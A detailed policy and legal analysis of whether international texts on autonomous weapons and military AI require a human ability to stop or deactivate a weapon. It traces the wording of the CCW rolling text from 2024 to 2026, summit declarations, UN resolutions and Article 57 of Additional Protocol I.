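Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) reprints the Chair's non-binding draft, which would require states to limit how long, how widely and on what scale a weapon operates. One way to do this is to ensure that the weapon "can be deactivated by a human operator after activation and/or" has a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanism.

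The words about the human operator are explicit stop wording, the top level of the test. They are clearer than the American declaration of February 2023 because they specify who deactivates the weapon. They also cover a drone that is working as designed, because they are not limited to "unintended behavior".

The "and/or" is a problem because a manufacturer could fit a timer instead of an operator's command and still meet the requirement. The draft therefore offered governments a stop capability as one of several options.

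Article 36, a British campaign group, welcomed the clause as a way to limit a weapon's operation but cautioned "against such mechanisms being seen as a solution in themselves". The caution is fair, and it applies to operator commands as much as to timers, because an off switch is of little use to a crew that doesn't know where or when its weapon will strike.

Article 36 pressed harder on other points. Its *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* (2025) names two major gaps in the next version, which lacks a duty on users to understand the system and stricter treatment of weapons that target people. A firmer power to stop a weapon is not among them, so even campaigners who read the drafts line by line did not treat it as a priority.

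The July draft also contained an outright ban on LAWS "that operate without appropriate control or human judgement". Governments that believe control includes the power to stop a weapon could have used this ban against weapons that nobody can stop. Article 36 still found a similar prohibition in the November 2024 version. By December 2025, the draft no longer contained it and stated only that human judgement and control "is needed" to comply with the law.

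### The December 2025 draft

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December, lists deactivation as a separate item among five measures. The wording had changed in several respects by then.

| Subject | July 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Force of the clause | States "must" | States "should" |
| Who deactivates the weapon | A human operator | Not specified |
| When | After activation | "In a timely manner" |
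| Alternative to deactivation | Self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | The same |
| Stated purpose | To limit duration, area and scale | To ensure human judgement and control |

The most important change is from "must" to "should", which turned a proposed requirement into a recommendation. Dropping the reference to a human operator also matters, because a machine like the "upper-level control system" in Russia's submissions would satisfy the December wording but not the part of the July clause about the operator.

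Two of the changes are improvements. One is the word "timely": a command that takes ten minutes to reach a drone due to strike in two minutes would not count. The other is that the draft presents deactivation as a means of ensuring human control, whereas in July it was a means of keeping an operation short and small.

Under another item in the list, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters "without human intervention". This stops the machine from giving itself a new task, but it does not let the crew change or cancel the task the machine already has.

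The wording is firmer at the end of the list, where states "must" take the measures into account when they design, develop and use LAWS. But this only requires them to consider the measures, so an engineer who considered an abort command and rejected it as too heavy would have taken it into account.

Adding an abort command to a weapon would not exempt it from the draft's rules, though it would under Germany's 2024 definition. The draft describes LAWS by their ability to identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention "in the execution of these tasks", so a drone that can do this is covered even if someone can call it back. Just before the group adopted its report, the Chair confirmed this approach for the final text, saying "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," according to a United Nations transcript.

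The changes between July 2024 and December 2025 are hard to attribute to particular governments. In den Bosch described the rolling text as his "best guess", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Acheson (2026) writes in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that In den Bosch's team made the December revisions. He was combining proposals from many delegations, so readers cannot tell from his draft who asked for a weaker verb.

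The December text, which included the deactivation clause, had considerable support. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). They included Costa Rica, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Mexico and Pakistan, which had all asked the Secretary-General for a means of stopping weapons. By the end of the March 2026 session, the number had passed 70 (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). That is more states than have endorsed any REAIM text, although they were backing a starting point for negotiations and not each clause in it.

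### Weapons that end their own operation

The alternatives in the clause come from landmine terminology. Under the CCW's protocol on mines, a self-destruction mechanism blows the mine up, a self-neutralisation mechanism makes it inoperable, and self-deactivation means that a vital part, such as the battery, is permanently exhausted. These devices were designed to protect people who walk across the ground weeks later, not to let an officer reverse a decision.

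A stop capability lets a commander act on information that arrives after launch, while a timer is set using only what the crew knew beforehand. Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition set to shut itself down after 40 minutes. Five minutes into the flight, a scout reports that the soldiers beside the armoured vehicles have surrendered. An abort command would let the commander end the attack at once, but with only a timer she has to wait 35 minutes and hope that the munition finds nothing to hit.

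A shorter timer would reduce the danger but also make the weapon less useful, so armed forces have a reason to set a long one. Automatic fault detection would not help, because the munition is not malfunctioning.

The advantage of self-deactivation is that it works when no command can get through. If an enemy jams the radio link, a timer will still end the flight. A good clause would therefore require both an operator's command wherever there is a link and an automatic shutdown for when the link fails. The drafts allow that combination but do not require it. Since a timer is much simpler to build than a secure link, many manufacturers would probably choose the timer.

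In a 2022 working paper, China listed "impossibility for termination", meaning that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, as one characteristic of an unacceptable autonomous weapon. The others include lethality and a complete lack of human control throughout the task. If a weapon must have all of these characteristics to be unacceptable, very few weapons would qualify.

### The dispute over control in September 2026

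The Chair circulated a draft of the final report in July 2026, and the group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September. By then the list had four measures instead of five. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked for the return of a rule restricting lethal autonomous weapons systems to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships, and for a ban on weapons triggered by the presence of people. It urged governments to keep the remaining measures at their "current level of detail", but it did not ask for a stronger stop clause.

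The phrase that came closest to stop wording in the debate appears to have been Ireland's. It would have people "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as the system operates. This is arguably a functional equivalent of stop wording, the middle level of the test, because someone who judges halfway through an attack that it has become unlawful can hardly give effect to that judgment without stopping the attack.

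According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore's delegate objected that the phrase seemed to demand constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is "impossible to operationalise". The delegate gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person has no time to intervene meaningfully.

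Singapore's example is a good one, but it proves less than Singapore wanted. No officer can assess each interceptor in the few seconds before it hits a missile, but an officer can still shut down the battery between salvos if it has started to track an airliner. Being able to act is also different from acting all the time. The ICRC's representative made a similar point in the same debate about two of the measures that used the word "can", saying that they require a user to be able to do certain things, not to actually do them.

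Other governments objected to the phrase "human judgment and control", which the Chair had changed to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old order made it easy to read the phrase as "ongoing human control over the operation of the system". Israel argued that people can exercise judgement when they design the weapon, plan the mission and decide to activate the weapon, without supervising it continuously. The United Kingdom also preferred the new order, arguing that "human mechanisms of control are only one facet" of the controls that a state may need.

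After the reordering, the adjective "human" no longer modifies "control". Under the new phrase, a government could more easily argue that a geographical limit programmed into a drone is enough control. Greece accepted the change only because the text elsewhere made clear that humans exercise the control.

At the March session, the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella, who coordinates a disarmament campaign. An officer could exercise good faith and care without having any means of recalling a weapon. Many delegations rejected the proposal as too weak.

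Governments also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "include inter alia" and "can limit" risked making essential safeguards optional. The ICRC insisted that the measures "are all required", even if the details vary from case to case. Canada replied that it did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations and wanted states to choose among them according to their circumstances. Under Canada's reading, a government could skip deactivation, including the timer, and rely on limits to the targets and the area.

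### What reached the final report

The deactivation clause was probably still in the draft in the final week. The ICRC said that the last of the four measures used "can" to describe something a user must be able to do, which fits the December wording, "can be deactivated". According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the Chair presented a revised draft that day and went through its main changes, but did not mention removing a clause on deactivation.

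He then moved the paragraphs on human control to an informal meeting that evening, and the group adopted the report the next day. A week later, In den Bosch introduced it to the Review Conference's preparatory committee. He said that it requires control and human judgement and specifies the "relevant measures" through which people exercise them. His speech, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, does not mention deactivation. The public statements therefore confirm that a list of measures survived, but not whether it still included deactivation. If deactivation was removed, they also do not show who removed it, because these paragraphs were negotiated in informal talks.

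In a statement shortly before the adoption, Türkiye named six paragraphs that use "must" and put on record that it took them to reflect existing obligations only. The paragraph with the control measures is not one of the six. This hints that the measures remained recommendations, but Türkiye said its list was incomplete. It added that references to control and human judgement should not "be read as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

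For some of the other cuts, the record is better.

- The Chair deleted a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring LAWS that cannot comply with humanitarian law. He explained that some delegations, which he did not name, rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss.
- He shortened a paragraph on national procedures for investigating incidents so that it would not interfere in "internal matters". Russia had asked him the day before to delete the whole paragraph for that reason, according to the United Nations transcript for 2 September.
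- He removed a clause under which humanitarian law applies regardless of the technology used. The United States had objected that some rules cover only particular weapons, such as mines.
- An explicit limit on the number of engagements had dropped out of the control measures before the debate. Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for it back.

The limit on engagements matters most for stopping a weapon. If a drone may attack only twice before it needs new approval, a person can halt the operation after the second attack. Without that limit, a separate abort command becomes more important.

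Switzerland warned on 3 September that the revised draft was already the minimum it could accept and that further deletions could make the whole package fail, but more changes followed. Austria later told the preparatory committee that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the result "significantly watered down".

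The Dutch foreign minister described the outcome more positively, as a consensus of 128 states, in a post quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The Chair had used the same number in the debate for the states whose views he had to reconcile. It includes some states, such as Türkiye, that joined the consensus with reservations, and it does not show how many governments spoke in favour of the text.

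### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group asked the Review Conference to consider and endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and to decide by consensus how the work should continue. It did not recommend treaty negotiations.

Governments interpreted this in opposite ways at the preparatory meeting. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and argued that more discussion would not settle the questions the group had left open. Russia welcomed the report but repeated its objections to new restrictions and its view that each state should choose its own methods of control, which would leave the decision about an off switch to each defence ministry. China hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate". A Reuters interview with the Chair from March, carried by ThePrint, had listed the United States and Russia among the opponents of new binding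 rules.

The Review Conference met from 16 to 21 November and gave the work a mandate that runs to 2028. The parties agreed to "elaborate" rather than "negotiate" rules and dropped the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions".

The change of verb may matter less than it seems, because the General Assembly used "elaborate" in 2019 when it set up the committee that wrote the UN's binding convention on cybercrime. But that mandate named a convention as the goal, and states that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons can now say they never agreed to negotiate one. Türkiye had already put on record in September that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a legally binding instrument.

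Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" is more of a setback for a stop clause. The phrase echoes the full title of the CCW, a convention on "prohibitions or restrictions" on certain weapons, and describes the two kinds of rule that supporters of a treaty want. A ban on weapons that nobody can call off would be a prohibition, and a duty to fit an abort command would be a restriction. The new mandate does not exclude either, but a delegation that proposes one can no longer cite the phrase to show that the parties agreed to write such a rule.

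## Whether human control already includes the power to stop

A stop clause under the new Geneva mandate would fill gaps left by the duty in humanitarian law to cancel unlawful attacks. A delegation that proposes one may well be told that it is unnecessary, because governments already accept human control in some form and nobody controls a weapon they cannot stop. If that is right, several of the nine texts already contain a stop provision. The argument can rest on the meaning of control or on the legal duty to cancel, and the legal version is much better.

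### What control consists of

The everyday meaning of "control" supports the argument that it includes the power to stop. Someone who can steer a car but not brake has at best partial control of it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has taken a similar view of weapons for years. The ICRC (2019) called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements" for dealing with the unpredictability of autonomous weapons. In its 2021 position, reprinted in ICRC (2022), it asked for rules to ensure "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation".

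*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, divided the means of control into three types: limits on the weapon, limits on the environment where armed forces use it, and arrangements for people to interact with the weapon. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* includes deactivation in the first and third types, both as a property of the weapon, like a fail-safe mechanism, and as something a supervisor does.

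Current practice supports the same conclusion. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. For example, the crew of a warship's close-in gun, which shoots down incoming missiles automatically, can cancel an engagement. Officers who have worked only with such equipment might think a clause on stopping it unnecessary. But the ICRC warns that loitering munitions, swarms and the rapid spread of AI in targeting could erode the present limits. An unwritten assumption based on today's weapons will not bind the designers of future ones.

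Arguing from the meaning of control is difficult because armed forces can use the items on these lists separately. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article on a military-education website, explains that human control takes a combination of the three types. A navy that strictly limited a weapon's targets and used it in an empty stretch of sea could fairly claim control, even with no means of recalling the weapon. The Red Cross's wording allows for this. Its 2021 position uses the phrase "human judgement and control" in the item on limits to duration, area and scale, which a commander can set beforehand, and lists deactivation as a separate item.

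The ICRC has also become more flexible about deactivation itself. By 2025, it wanted users to be able to deactivate a weapon "to the maximum extent feasible", with a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism where this is not feasible. The ICRC (2026) again accepted such mechanisms "where necessary". These concessions are sensible, because users may be unable to reach a weapon that is underwater or whose radio link is jammed, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that control always includes the power to stop.

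### Control before launch

Some states argue that humanitarian law does not necessarily oblige anyone to stay in control of an autonomous weapon between activating it and the moment it strikes. SIPRI (2023) reports that they made this argument at a workshop in Stockholm and elsewhere. In the American and British view, people can make the judgements the law requires well in advance if the technology and the circumstances allow it.

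*Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) quotes Shelby Smith's description of the Israeli Harpy NG, a loitering munition that hunts enemy radars and can stay in the air for up to nine hours. Smith suggested that limits on range make such munitions a possible model for weapons with "an element of control without the need for human monitoring". On this account, the air force controls the munition by fixing where it can fly and what it can hit, even if nobody can recall it.

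Jensen, an American law professor, denies that the law requires human judgement in selecting and attacking targets. He cites the US government lawyer Paul Ney, who said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of applying the law but should not be "an end in itself". Britain told the Geneva group that year that human control comes from the cumulative effect of many safeguards over a weapon's life. A stop command could be one of these safeguards, but Britain's description of human control does not require one.

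Jensen also uses a scenario by the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot bombs a target hidden by bad weather. The pilot has neither gathered the intelligence nor done the legal analysis, and relies on the planners, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance system. Ekelhof concludes that many people share control over a targeting decision, which is a fair description of modern air forces. The more people share control, the more an armed force depends on a way to pass on a stop order. If a planner learns after take-off that the target is a school, for example, she has to tell someone who can still call off the attack.

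Several other states and experts think that judgements about an attack stay valid only if people make them reasonably close to it in time. Grounded Curiosity similarly argues that earlier human input "cannot substitute" for control during use and that autonomous systems may need to run at human speed. Slowing them to human speed would remove the cause of the speed problem, but armed forces often buy these weapons for their speed.

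This is the better argument as advice on safety, but it fails as a reading of what governments have agreed, because governments that see human control as something exercised before launch have accepted the same wording as everyone else. Britain could endorse both the Call to Action and the Pathways to Action without changing its view, and the United States could likewise sponsor the 2024 resolution, which refers to human judgement and control.

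### The duty to cancel an attack

The legal version of the argument has a firmer basis. In the Seoul Blueprint and the Pathways to Action, governments affirm international humanitarian law by name, while in the Call to Action they refer to "international legal obligations" in general. Those obligations include, for its parties, Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57(2)(b) of the Protocol, armed forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that any one of these conditions holds:

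- the objective is not a military one;
- the objective is subject to special protection, as a hospital is;
- the incidental harm to be expected from the attack, whether civilian deaths, civilian injuries, damage to civilian objects or several of these together, would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

This duty is binding, and once an attack is under way it requires more of people than anything in the REAIM texts or the Assembly's resolutions. Cancelling or suspending an attack is disengagement as this report uses the term.

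An officer cannot carry out the duty with a weapon that nobody can stop. The ICRC therefore concludes that designers need to build autonomous weapons so that the user can monitor the circumstances and, where appropriate, intervene and deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner". Jensen disagrees with the ICRC about human judgement but reaches a similar conclusion, which is a reason to take it seriously. He writes that all autonomous weapons must have the capacity to cancel or suspend an attack, and calls this "at least in part a design requirement" for states to test when they review a weapon.

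They differ, however, on who cancels the attack. Article 57(2)(b) does not specify an actor, whereas the preceding paragraph addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Jensen would allow a weapon to cancel on evidence "developed internally", which could come from its own sensors. A drone that turns away by itself when its camera detects a red cross on a roof would satisfy him, even if no person could call it off. That feature would be valuable, but it would not count as a stop capability.

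It is also unclear how long the duty to cancel an attack under Article 57 lasts. Jensen accepts that nobody can cancel some attacks once they have begun, such as the firing of a missile or a field gun. He quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who trace the problem back to the first human who "hurled a rock in anger". No one reads Article 57 as a ban on artillery. If launching a loitering munition is like firing a shell, the duty ends at launch, but if the attack continues until the munition strikes, the duty lasts until then.

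The ICRC leans towards the longer duty. It expects commanders to keep collecting information during an attack as far as feasible, and it argues that instructions issued in advance are not enough because the obligation to cancel continues. This is surely the more sensible reading for a munition that circles for nine hours, because its crew has far longer to learn something new than a gunner, who has a few seconds.

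Two qualifications in the law could still let a state avoid building an abort command. The duty to cancel arises only when the problem "becomes apparent", and very little becomes apparent to the crew of a drone that sends back no pictures. The wider duty to take precautions covers only what is feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A government that left out the abort command could therefore benefit from the omission by arguing that its crew had no feasible way to stop the strike.

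The Red Cross seeks to close this loophole by applying the duty earlier, when a commander chooses a weapon. In its view, using an autonomous weapon does not excuse her from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a drone strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, the law may require her to use a slower drone or a crew-controlled guided missile instead, if she can. Between two autonomous weapons, she may have to choose the one that can be deactivated quickly.

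That is persuasive, but it helps only if the army's weapon has an abort command. The defence ministry decides whether it will have one years earlier, when it writes the specification. Article 36 of the Protocol applies at that stage, since it requires parties to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". But a reviewer could approve a drone without an abort command for use over open sea far from shipping, and the army might later want to use it over a town. The review would then be evidence against the army, but the drone would still have no abort command.

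The Red Cross itself does not treat the matter as settled. It acknowledges that states disagree about which design requirements follow from existing law, and it wants a treaty partly for that reason. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions supports its caution. Article 57 had set out a general duty of precaution three decades earlier, but the governments negotiating the convention still spelled out that the submunitions they left outside the ban must have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. They evidently did not rely on the general duty to produce those features.

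### What the duty leaves out

Article 57(2)(b) covers attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. Decision-support software does not commit acts of violence, although an air force that follows its advice may. If a program wrongly identifies a grain silo as a missile store, the staff must call off the strike once they notice the error. Article 57(2)(b) does not require them to take the program offline, so it could misidentify other silos.

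A more general duty in Article 57(1) may help, because it requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, not only in attacks. An officer who knowingly leaves a faulty targeting program running would probably not meet this duty, but it is so broad that she might comply without stopping the program, by having a colleague double-check every recommendation. The Red Cross has argued that decision-support systems used in attacks must be designed to enable combatants to make the judgements that the law requires. This argument concerns what people can understand and decide, and does not extend to the power to switch a system off.

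Cyber tools raise the same difficulty. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a guide from a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, describes the relevant duties as applying only to people who plan, decide on or carry out attacks. A cyber operation that wrecks a power station's turbines would count as an attack, but one that only copies files generally would not. If a file-copying tool began to spread through a hospital's network without damaging anything, its operators would have good reason to stop it, but probably no duty to do so under Article 57(2)(b).

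Some important military powers, including the United States, India, Israel and Türkiye, are not parties to the Protocol. Customary law, which binds states through general practice they accept as law, fills much of this gap. The ICRC links Article 57(2)(b) to Rule 19 of its customary law study, which requires each party to a conflict to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack on similar grounds. Additional Protocol I covers international conflicts, but customary rules on the conduct of hostilities also apply in civil wars, as the ICRC's casebook explains.

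Custom thus requires more states to cancel an unlawful attack, but it does not make the duty stricter. Rule 19 includes the qualifier "everything feasible", which is absent from Article 57(2)(b). Rule 19 has no clause on weapon design either, so a state outside the Protocol has at least as much room to argue that it need not build an abort command.

### Forty seconds before a strike

Suppose an army sends six drones to destroy rocket launchers mounted on trucks. The first drone hits a mobile crane, which its software has mistaken for a launcher. An operator watching the video sees that the wreck is a crane. A second drone is already aiming at another crane, which has a driver in the cab, and will strike in 40 seconds.

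Governments wrote the summit texts, the resolution and the Protocol mainly for states, so the demands would reach operators and designers through national orders and contracts. The table shows which demands would reach each group.

| Text | For the operator | For the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action | Oversee the drones, understand their limitations and remain accountable | Provide appropriate safeguards, with enough research and testing before the army adopts the drones |
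| Blueprint for Action | Remain responsible, keep an appropriate involvement and understand what the software produces | Reduce the risk of malfunctions through safeguards and testing |
| Pathways to Action | Complete the training and answer for actions and omissions | Test the drones for defined uses and work on the interface |
| Resolution 80/58 | No specific action; safeguards relating to human judgement and control | The same general safeguards, with no design feature named |
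| Article 57 | Cancel or suspend the strike on the second crane | No express requirement; the Red Cross and Jensen infer an ability to cancel |

The operator could meet every demand in the first four rows and still not stop the drones from destroying the second crane. She is trained, understands that the software confuses cranes with launchers, and is overseeing the drones. The REAIM text from A Coruña comes nearest to giving her a reason to act, because she would have to account for failing to act. UN General Assembly resolution 80/58 gives her even less reason, because it mentions human judgement only in its preamble.

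Of the five texts, only Article 57 gives a clear answer. Once it is apparent that the target is a crane on a building site, which is not a military objective, the army must call off the strike if it can. That depends on how long an abort takes, as well as on whether the drone has an abort button. With 40 seconds until impact, an operator who needs 15 seconds to be sure of what she has seen, 10 to reach the officer who may authorise an abort and 5 for the drone to respond can stop the strike with 10 seconds to spare. If the authorisation has to come from a headquarters that takes 30 seconds to answer, the abort comes too late. The article does not specify who must hold the authority to abort, although a state that takes the duty seriously would give it to someone close to the screen.

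If the drones have no abort command, the operator can't stop the strike, and the legal questions are about the decision to launch. The commander may have breached the duty of precaution if she could have sent drones that allow intervention. On the ICRC's reading, she also carried out an indiscriminate attack if she could reasonably have expected civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes, as she might in a port full of cranes. These arguments may establish who was at fault, but only after the drones have struck the driver.

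The two strikes may also differ in law. SIPRI found that states and experts seem to agree that an incident is not a violation if it came from an error that nobody intended or foresaw and the party had taken due care. The strike on the first crane might meet that test. The second would be much harder to excuse, because by then the operator knew about the error. If she could not stop the drone, the army would have to show that fielding it without an abort command was compatible with due care, and states disagree on that point.

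Article 57 is of limited help to the designer. If the designer's employer accepts the Red Cross's or Jensen's view, the specification will include a means of cancelling a strike. Jensen's view would allow this to be an automatic check, in which the drone compares its target with stored images before firing. That check could fail here, because software that mistook a crane for a launcher may well do so again. The REAIM text from Seoul would not solve this problem, since an engineer could comply with it by improving the training images alone.

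The answer also depends on which vehicle the drones attack. If they hit the enemy's ammunition lorries instead of its launchers, the software is just as faulty, but the lorries are military objectives. Article 57(2)(b) then requires stopping the attack only if the expected harm to civilians is excessive. If the second drone is aiming at one of the army's own recovery trucks, the paragraph does not apply, since it concerns attacks on the adversary. A commander would want to stop the drones in both cases. The American guideline of February 2023 would cover the lorries and the recovery trucks as well as the cranes, because it applies whenever a system shows unintended behaviour.

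## Why broad agreements stay general

After February 2023, governments drafting summit texts and Assembly resolutions could have copied the American guideline on disengaging or deactivating systems, but they did not. The evidence about their reasons is uneven. Transcripts of the Geneva talks exist, and the sponsors' October 2024 draft of the first resolution on military AI is public. For the summit texts, the evidence is mostly the final wording and a few remarks by participants, so explanations rely largely on comparing them with texts that do mention stopping.

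Two texts from outside the summits and the UN are useful comparisons. In 2021, NATO's 30 allies adopted principles for military AI that include the ability to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a civilian text from an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, gained a clause on overriding AI systems when it was revised in 2024.

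| Text | Support | Subject | Wording on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles, 2021 | 30 allies | Military AI | Deactivation as an example |
| Call to Action, 2023 | 57 states | Military AI | None |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 54 states by March 2024 | Military AI | Deactivation as an example |
| OECD Recommendation, as revised in 2024 | At least 47 states and the EU | AI in general | Override |
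| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | 61 states | Military AI | None |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | 118 votes | AI in nuclear command | None |
| Resolution 80/57, 2025 | 164 votes | LAWS | None |
| Resolution 80/58, 2025 | 167 votes | Military AI | None |
| Geneva rolling text, December 2025 | Chair's draft; more than 70 states later willing to negotiate from it | LAWS | Deactivation, or a mechanism such as self-destruction |
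| Pathways to Action, 2026 | 45 states | Military AI | None |

### Numbers and consensus

A government is more likely to reject a text because it includes a clause the government dislikes than because it lacks one the government wants, so texts with more signatories will probably be less detailed. At a panel Carnegie Council co-hosted during the Seoul summit, Kenneth Payne of King's College London said that talk about norms "can easily pick off the low-hanging fruit" but has trouble getting much further.

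The number of supporters is not the main reason broad agreements stay general, because the texts with the fewest supporters are not the most specific. The Pathways to Action has the least support of the three REAIM texts and no wording on stopping a system, while the Political Declaration has more support and mentions deactivation. The need for consensus also explains little. NATO decides by consensus, and its allies accepted deactivation as an example. In Geneva, where any state could block the result, a stop clause reached the Chair's drafts, though it may not have survived into the final report. The General Assembly can outvote objectors, but it has never adopted a stop clause.

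The number of states involved probably affects how firm the wording is. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, a note in the American Journal of International Law, reported on 30 October 2023 that no endorsing states had been announced. Two days later, the revised text had 32 endorsements, and it mentioned the ability to deactivate systems only as an example, no longer as a requirement. The softer clause may have helped win endorsements, but this is only an inference, because the negotiators had also dropped the nuclear guideline.

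Who wrote the first draft also matters. The journal note describes the Declaration as "internationalizing" existing Pentagon and NATO texts. In 2020 the Pentagon made "governability" one of its five principles for AI, and that principle already called for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems. Steene and Jenks likewise trace the Declaration's paragraph on bias to a Pentagon principle and note its similarity to NATO's version. American officials therefore did not have to invent a stop clause or persuade their own armed forces to accept one. When they softened the clause in November, they brought it close to NATO's formula, which many of the governments whose support they wanted had already approved.

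The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first two summits and led the work on the 2024 resolution. Neither country had listed an off switch among the necessary measures in its own submissions, which is consistent with the idea that a text reflects its first drafters. Spain's case supports that idea less well, because its defence ministry's AI strategy provides for deactivation but the text from the summit it hosted has no deactivation clause.

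### One text for many systems

The Call to Action covers everything from logistics software to autonomous weapons. Teeratanabodee (2023), in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, called it "broad and ambiguous" and argued that rules for autonomous weapons should differ from rules for supply systems. RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) adds that military AI, unlike missiles, cannot be counted, which makes it hard to define in a legal review.

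Stopping also differs from system to system. Stopping a loitering munition means calling off its dive. A cyber tool that has copied itself onto hundreds of machines may have no single off switch. Clerks can shut down a program that allocates ammunition, but doing so during a battle may leave a brigade without shells.

These are good reasons for a flexible clause, but they don't explain why there is none. The Declaration covers payroll software and the OECD's text covers AI of every kind, yet both have wording on stopping. The resolutions on autonomous weapons and nuclear command are much narrower and have no such wording. In the Pathways to Action, governments dealt with breadth by making the degree of human involvement depend on factors such as the system's function and "the risks and benefits involved", and they could have used the same factors for stop functions. The claim that broad scope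 is the cause is inferred from analysts' criticism of the texts, not from any known statement by the drafters.

### Words that states can share

Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, imagines three states that all support "meaningful human control" over weapons. State X thinks a person must approve each action, State Y thinks a person must be able to oversee the weapon and veto its actions, and State Z thinks the original programming provides enough control. Only State Y's view clearly includes a power to stop, because an operator in State X may approve a launch and then be unable to call the missile back. All three could vote for a resolution that mentions "human judgment and control".

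Crootof, a legal scholar, sees advantages in vague terms. States often find it easier to agree on a vague principle first and work out its meaning later. They agree on a right to life, for example, while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. A flexible term can also cover weapons not yet built. But she wanted to rule out any reading of human control that would weaken existing humanitarian law. That limit would help with stopping military AI, because the law includes the duty to cancel an unlawful attack.

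Experts who tried to define the term also disagreed about whether control requires the ability to stop a weapon or an attack. Of four definitions in Crootof's collection, three included some form of this ability. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of academics, required "a means for the rapid suspension or abortion of the attack". The Red Cross included the ability to deactivate a weapon. Article 36 asked for "a potential for timely intervention", which is weaker. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, listed informed decisions, sufficient information, and design, testing and training that ensure effective control, but did not list aborting an attack separately.

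Some governments saw the vagueness as a defect early on. CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) records that some had called the concept "vague and unhelpful" that week. The United States preferred "appropriate human judgment". The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes a 2016 briefing paper that compared the two terms for delegates in Geneva. The Seoul phrase "human judgement and control" combines the key word from each side. It looks like a compromise, though that is a guess from the wording.

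The Geneva talks provide better evidence. In September 2026, Israel and Britain backed changing the wording to "control and human judgment" because it left more room for their own policies. Diplomats probably behaved similarly at the summits, which many of the same states attended.

Critics think the drawbacks of this flexibility outweigh its benefits. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, argues that "meaningful" has lost meaning as states have continued to dispute it. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* concludes that the term has yet to set a clear and enforceable standard. According to Opinio Juris' *'Responsible AI' in the Military Domain*, "responsible" has the same weakness because each state can define it for itself, and a state that wants no binding rules can still appear to be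 acting.

Crootof hoped that states would fill in the details later, but the results have been mixed. The OECD added an override clause to a general text after five years. The General Assembly asked about the role of humans in 2023, affirmed it in 2024, and repeated that affirmation in 2025. In Geneva, details were included early but later weakened.

The usefulness of vague wording explains well why no text defines human control, but less well why governments did not add a separate sentence on stopping. Governments can agree that a malfunctioning drone should have an off switch even if they disagree about what control means. The United States, for example, holds that people can exercise the necessary judgement long before a strike, yet it wrote the clearest deactivation guideline.

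### Texts that commission further work

The Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons mostly request reports, arrange consultations and encourage the experts in Geneva to finish their draft. A stop clause would be out of place in them because it is a substantive rule, and these resolutions mainly organize the work of negotiating rules. This explanation needs less guesswork than the others because it rests on the resolutions' operative paragraphs.

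This explanation also fits the 2024 resolution on military AI. RSIS argues that the resolution, with the report it requested, in effect placed the REAIM process inside a larger forum. If that was its main purpose, the sponsors needed votes more than detail. James Black of RAND Europe described the debate at Seoul as "still in the problem-finding, not problem-solving, phase", and governments tend to request reports at that stage.

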